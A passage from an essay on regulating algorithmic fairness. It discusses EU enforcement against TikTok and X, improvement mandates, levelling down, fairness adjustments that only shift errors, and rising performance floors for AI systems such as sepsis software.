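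The quickest result concerned a new feature that TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024, a programme that rewarded people for watching videos and inviting friends. TikTok had not assessed the risks beforehand. The Commission opened a case within weeks, and in August TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU. Withdrawing it was easy because nobody depended on it yet.

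Changing an established feed is harder. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges and transparency failures, not for failing to reduce the risks of its recommender system. In February 2026 it took the preliminary view that TikTok had not done enough about the addictive effects of features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. TikTok could reply, and the preliminary view did not itself require any change. Still, the Commission was questioning features that had been in use for years, which would not happen under a rule that only compares each new version with the last.

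The amended AI Act also relies on this system. For AI built into a very large platform, the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits will be the starting point for judging compliance.

### Cost and vague duties

Searching for fairer alternatives costs money and may find none. An improvement mandate can also delay a useful product while its developer keeps testing. Upturn responds, as Black and colleagues do, that the search adds little work to ordinary development. It also distinguishes a reasonable search from older proposals that would have made companies prove that no fairer alternative existed. A company can show which alternatives it tried even though it can't be certain that it tried them all.

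Upturn's best example is how the IRS chooses whom to audit. Researchers compared a model that predicted whether a person had underpaid with one that predicted how much. The first selected a disproportionate number of Black and lower-income taxpayers, while the second shifted audits towards people with higher incomes. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses. Making the first model more accurate would not have revealed this option, because it came from changing what the model predicted. But Upturn goes too far in suggesting that a fairer and equally accurate model almost certainly exists, given what Upstart's monitor found.

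A harder objection is that nobody knows what the duty requires. Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, imagine a court choosing among three tools that predict whether defendants are dangerous:

- Option A is fairly accurate, but more often overstates the risk for Black and male defendants.
- Option B makes errors equally often for every group, but makes slightly more of them.
- Option C is as accurate as A and as even-handed as B, but needs more sensitive personal data.

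A law that requires accuracy, fairness and privacy without ranking them lets a critic fault a result on any of the three. Bambauer and Zarsky argue that regulators routinely set abstract goals in advance and criticise particular results afterwards. One of their examples is a White House document that cited a study of three fictional loan applicants, each from a different university, and presented the differences in their loan prices as discrimination. The universities differed in much besides their students' race, including test scores.

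Bambauer and Zarsky conclude that if the law sets no priorities, a tool should count as "fair enough" when its developer has made deliberate, well-considered trade-offs. This standard protects careful developers from impossible demands, but it could also protect a company that writes a thoughtful memo defending the system it already has. Bambauer and Zarsky accept that regulators should act against needlessly biased tools, and they suggest that the care-management algorithm could probably have been improved without reducing other kinds of fairness. Their objection is therefore strongest when any further improvement would require a sacrifice, and an organisation that has never looked for improvements cannot know that it has reached this point.

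Regulators can make an improvement mandate less vague by naming the measure, the groups and the target in advance. For example, "catch at least 78% of sepsis cases in every group, and raise no more false alarms than today" is much easier to check than "reduce bias in sepsis software", although people will still disagree about whether 78% is the right figure.

### Levelling down and fixes that only move errors

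A badly written mandate can reward a company for making one group worse off. The sepsis software catches 80% of cases in white patients and 70% in Black patients. A vendor could eliminate the gap by lowering the rate for white patients to 70%. The software would then miss ten more of every 100 white patients with sepsis, and no Black patient would benefit. Philosophers call this levelling down. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell warned in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that common methods for equalising groups' results often work this way.

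The simplest remedy is for the mandate to require fewer missed cases instead of a smaller gap. If the vendor has to catch more cases in the worst-served group, it can't comply by catching fewer in the other group. A non-regression rule for each group would also block levelling down, but as in the lending example, it would block large gains for one group whenever the other lost a little.

A loss for one group is levelling down only if it helps nobody. The care-management programme had limited places, so giving more of them to sick Black patients meant giving fewer to healthier white patients, who needed them less. A mandate should forbid levelling down, but it cannot rule out every loss.

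Some fixes only move errors around. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied software that predicts which students will finish their courses, so that advisers can contact those likely to drop out. Colleges usually buy such software and can't change how it works. Using 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario, the researchers tried six ways of adjusting a model's predictions without changing the model itself.

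The adjustments shifted disparities between groups but did not consistently reduce them. Two adjustments favoured groups that were already doing well, because the study's versions used a group's size to decide which groups were disadvantaged. A college could therefore report better fairness scores while struggling students still received no call from an adviser. The study covers one college and simulates the limits that a vendor's contract would impose, so results may differ elsewhere. But the findings are a good reason to place the main duty on developers, who can change the target and the training data. Buyers can help by using their contracts to ask for improvements, as both OMB memorandums encourage agencies to do.

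### When strict rules prolong old systems

Strict requirements for new software make it more expensive, so a hospital may keep its old software longer. Suppose the old software leads to 100 serious errors a year. Under a strict standard, new software would cause 40 errors a year, but its price would delay the purchase. Under a looser standard, the hospital could immediately buy software that causes 60. Over ten years:

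| | Errors in ten years |
|---|---|
| Looser standard, no delay | 10 × 60 = 600 |
| Strict standard, three-year delay | 3 × 100 + 7 × 40 = 580 |
| Strict standard, four-year delay | 4 × 100 + 6 × 40 = 640 |

The strict standard does better only if the delay is shorter than about three years and four months. Its benefits also come later, so patients are worse off under it in the first few years. The objection is therefore sound, but it depends on how much the standard delays replacement. The delay for software cannot be inferred from the power plant estimates, because software is usually cheaper to replace. But some software stays in use for a long time, as Classic FICO did in the mortgage market.

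The objection applies mainly to laws that exempt old systems. If old software also had to meet the standard within, say, three years, organisations could no longer avoid the cost by keeping it. Upgrading would be expensive for hospitals with little money, so a regulator might give them more time or financial help. A permanent exemption is a poor substitute for such help because it also covers organisations that could easily afford to upgrade.

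### Combined designs

A law can combine a non-regression rule with pressure to improve. The Clean Water Act does this with national minimum standards, permits that expire and a ban on backsliding. For AI, a regulator could start by setting an absolute minimum standard for every system, whatever it replaces. If sepsis software had to catch at least 75% of cases in each group, the hospital's current software, which catches only 70% in Black patients, would fail even if every rival product had the same fault.

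A floor does not protect gains above it, so it should rise when a system has proven that it can do better. Suppose an update detects sepsis in 78% of 2,000 Black patients who have it in a test. The one-sided 95% lower bound is about 76.5%, and the regulator could make that the new floor for the group. With only 600 patients, the bound would be about 75.2%, so the floor would hardly rise. Using the lower bound prevents a lucky test result from setting a floor that the software cannot meet. Performance could still decline slightly without falling below the floor, but the regulator can reduce that margin by collecting more data.

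A rising standard can discourage improvement. Soviet factories that exceeded their targets often received higher ones the next year, so managers learned to hold back production. A software vendor might also hold back improvements if it had to maintain each one permanently. Japan's approach reduces this problem because the best product sets the standard for all manufacturers, so the company that makes it already complies and its rivals have to catch up.

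Approvals can also expire. When a five-year approval runs out, the vendor would have to show that the software still works and compare it with the best products then on sale, which puts the burden of proof on the owner of the old system. The expiry date has to be enforced, however. American regulators may let an old water permit continue past its expiry date if the plant applied for renewal on time, so a backlog can keep outdated limits in force for years. Switching off software automatically could be worse than leaving it in use if the hospital has nothing to replace it. A regulator could allow a short extension where withdrawal would endanger patients, and publish the reasons.

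None of these measures ensures that anyone looks for improvements not yet on the market. That requires a duty to search, like the one Black and colleagues propose for lenders and employers. The duty should include trying different targets, since the tax audits and the care-management programme both show how much the target can matter. It should also include collecting some data on people the current system turns away, to address selective labels. The effort required should depend on the harm. A national vendor of sepsis software can run large tests, while a small clinic might only have to report errors and ask its vendor what it has done about them.

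The parts can conflict. A floor that never falls for any group would have blocked the 2021 kidney equation. A regulator could borrow from the Clean Water Act's exceptions and let one group's figure fall when new evidence shows the old standard was wrong, provided every group stays above the absolute minimum. Whoever asks for the exception should have to prove the error, or companies will use exceptions to undo improvements they find expensive.
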